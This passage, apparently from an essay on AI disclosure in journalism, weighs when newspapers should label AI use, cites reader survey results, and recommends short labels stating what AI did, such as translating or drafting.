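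One reason to label only substantial use of AI is that readers may misunderstand the label. If they take "AI-generated" to mean that an article had no human author, putting it on a reporter's story that AI only polished leaves them less well informed than no label would. People could also learn to ignore notices if they see too many. Some participants in the study by Prajod and colleagues compared long notices to the cookie statements that people accept without reading.

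Fabrizio Gilardi goes further in The Swiss Times' *People distrust AI-generated headlines*, arguing that it makes more sense to separate problematic content from unproblematic content than AI content from non-AI content. This is good advice for social media companies, because a false story does the same harm whoever wrote it. It suits newspapers less well, because their readers want to know who did the reporting, and an accurate article can still mislead them about that.

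Publishers would decide what counts as "substantial", and they have an interest in setting the threshold high, while readers would set it lower. Altay and Gilardi asked people how strongly they agreed with labelling various uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. Writing a whole article scored 5.8, and the other uses averaged 5.1, still well above the neutral score of 4. Among the newsrooms' readers, at least half called disclosure "extremely important" for every use except translation, where 43% did.

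A label that says what AI did avoids much of this conflict. "AI translated this article and an editor checked it" is short and doesn't suggest that AI did everything. In the Trusting News experiments, disclosing AI translation made almost no difference to trust. Newspapers should put such a line on any article that AI drafted or translated and under any image it made, where readers will see it without clicking. They can cover spell-checking in a public policy, since a notice about it on each article would tell readers almost nothing about who did the journalism.
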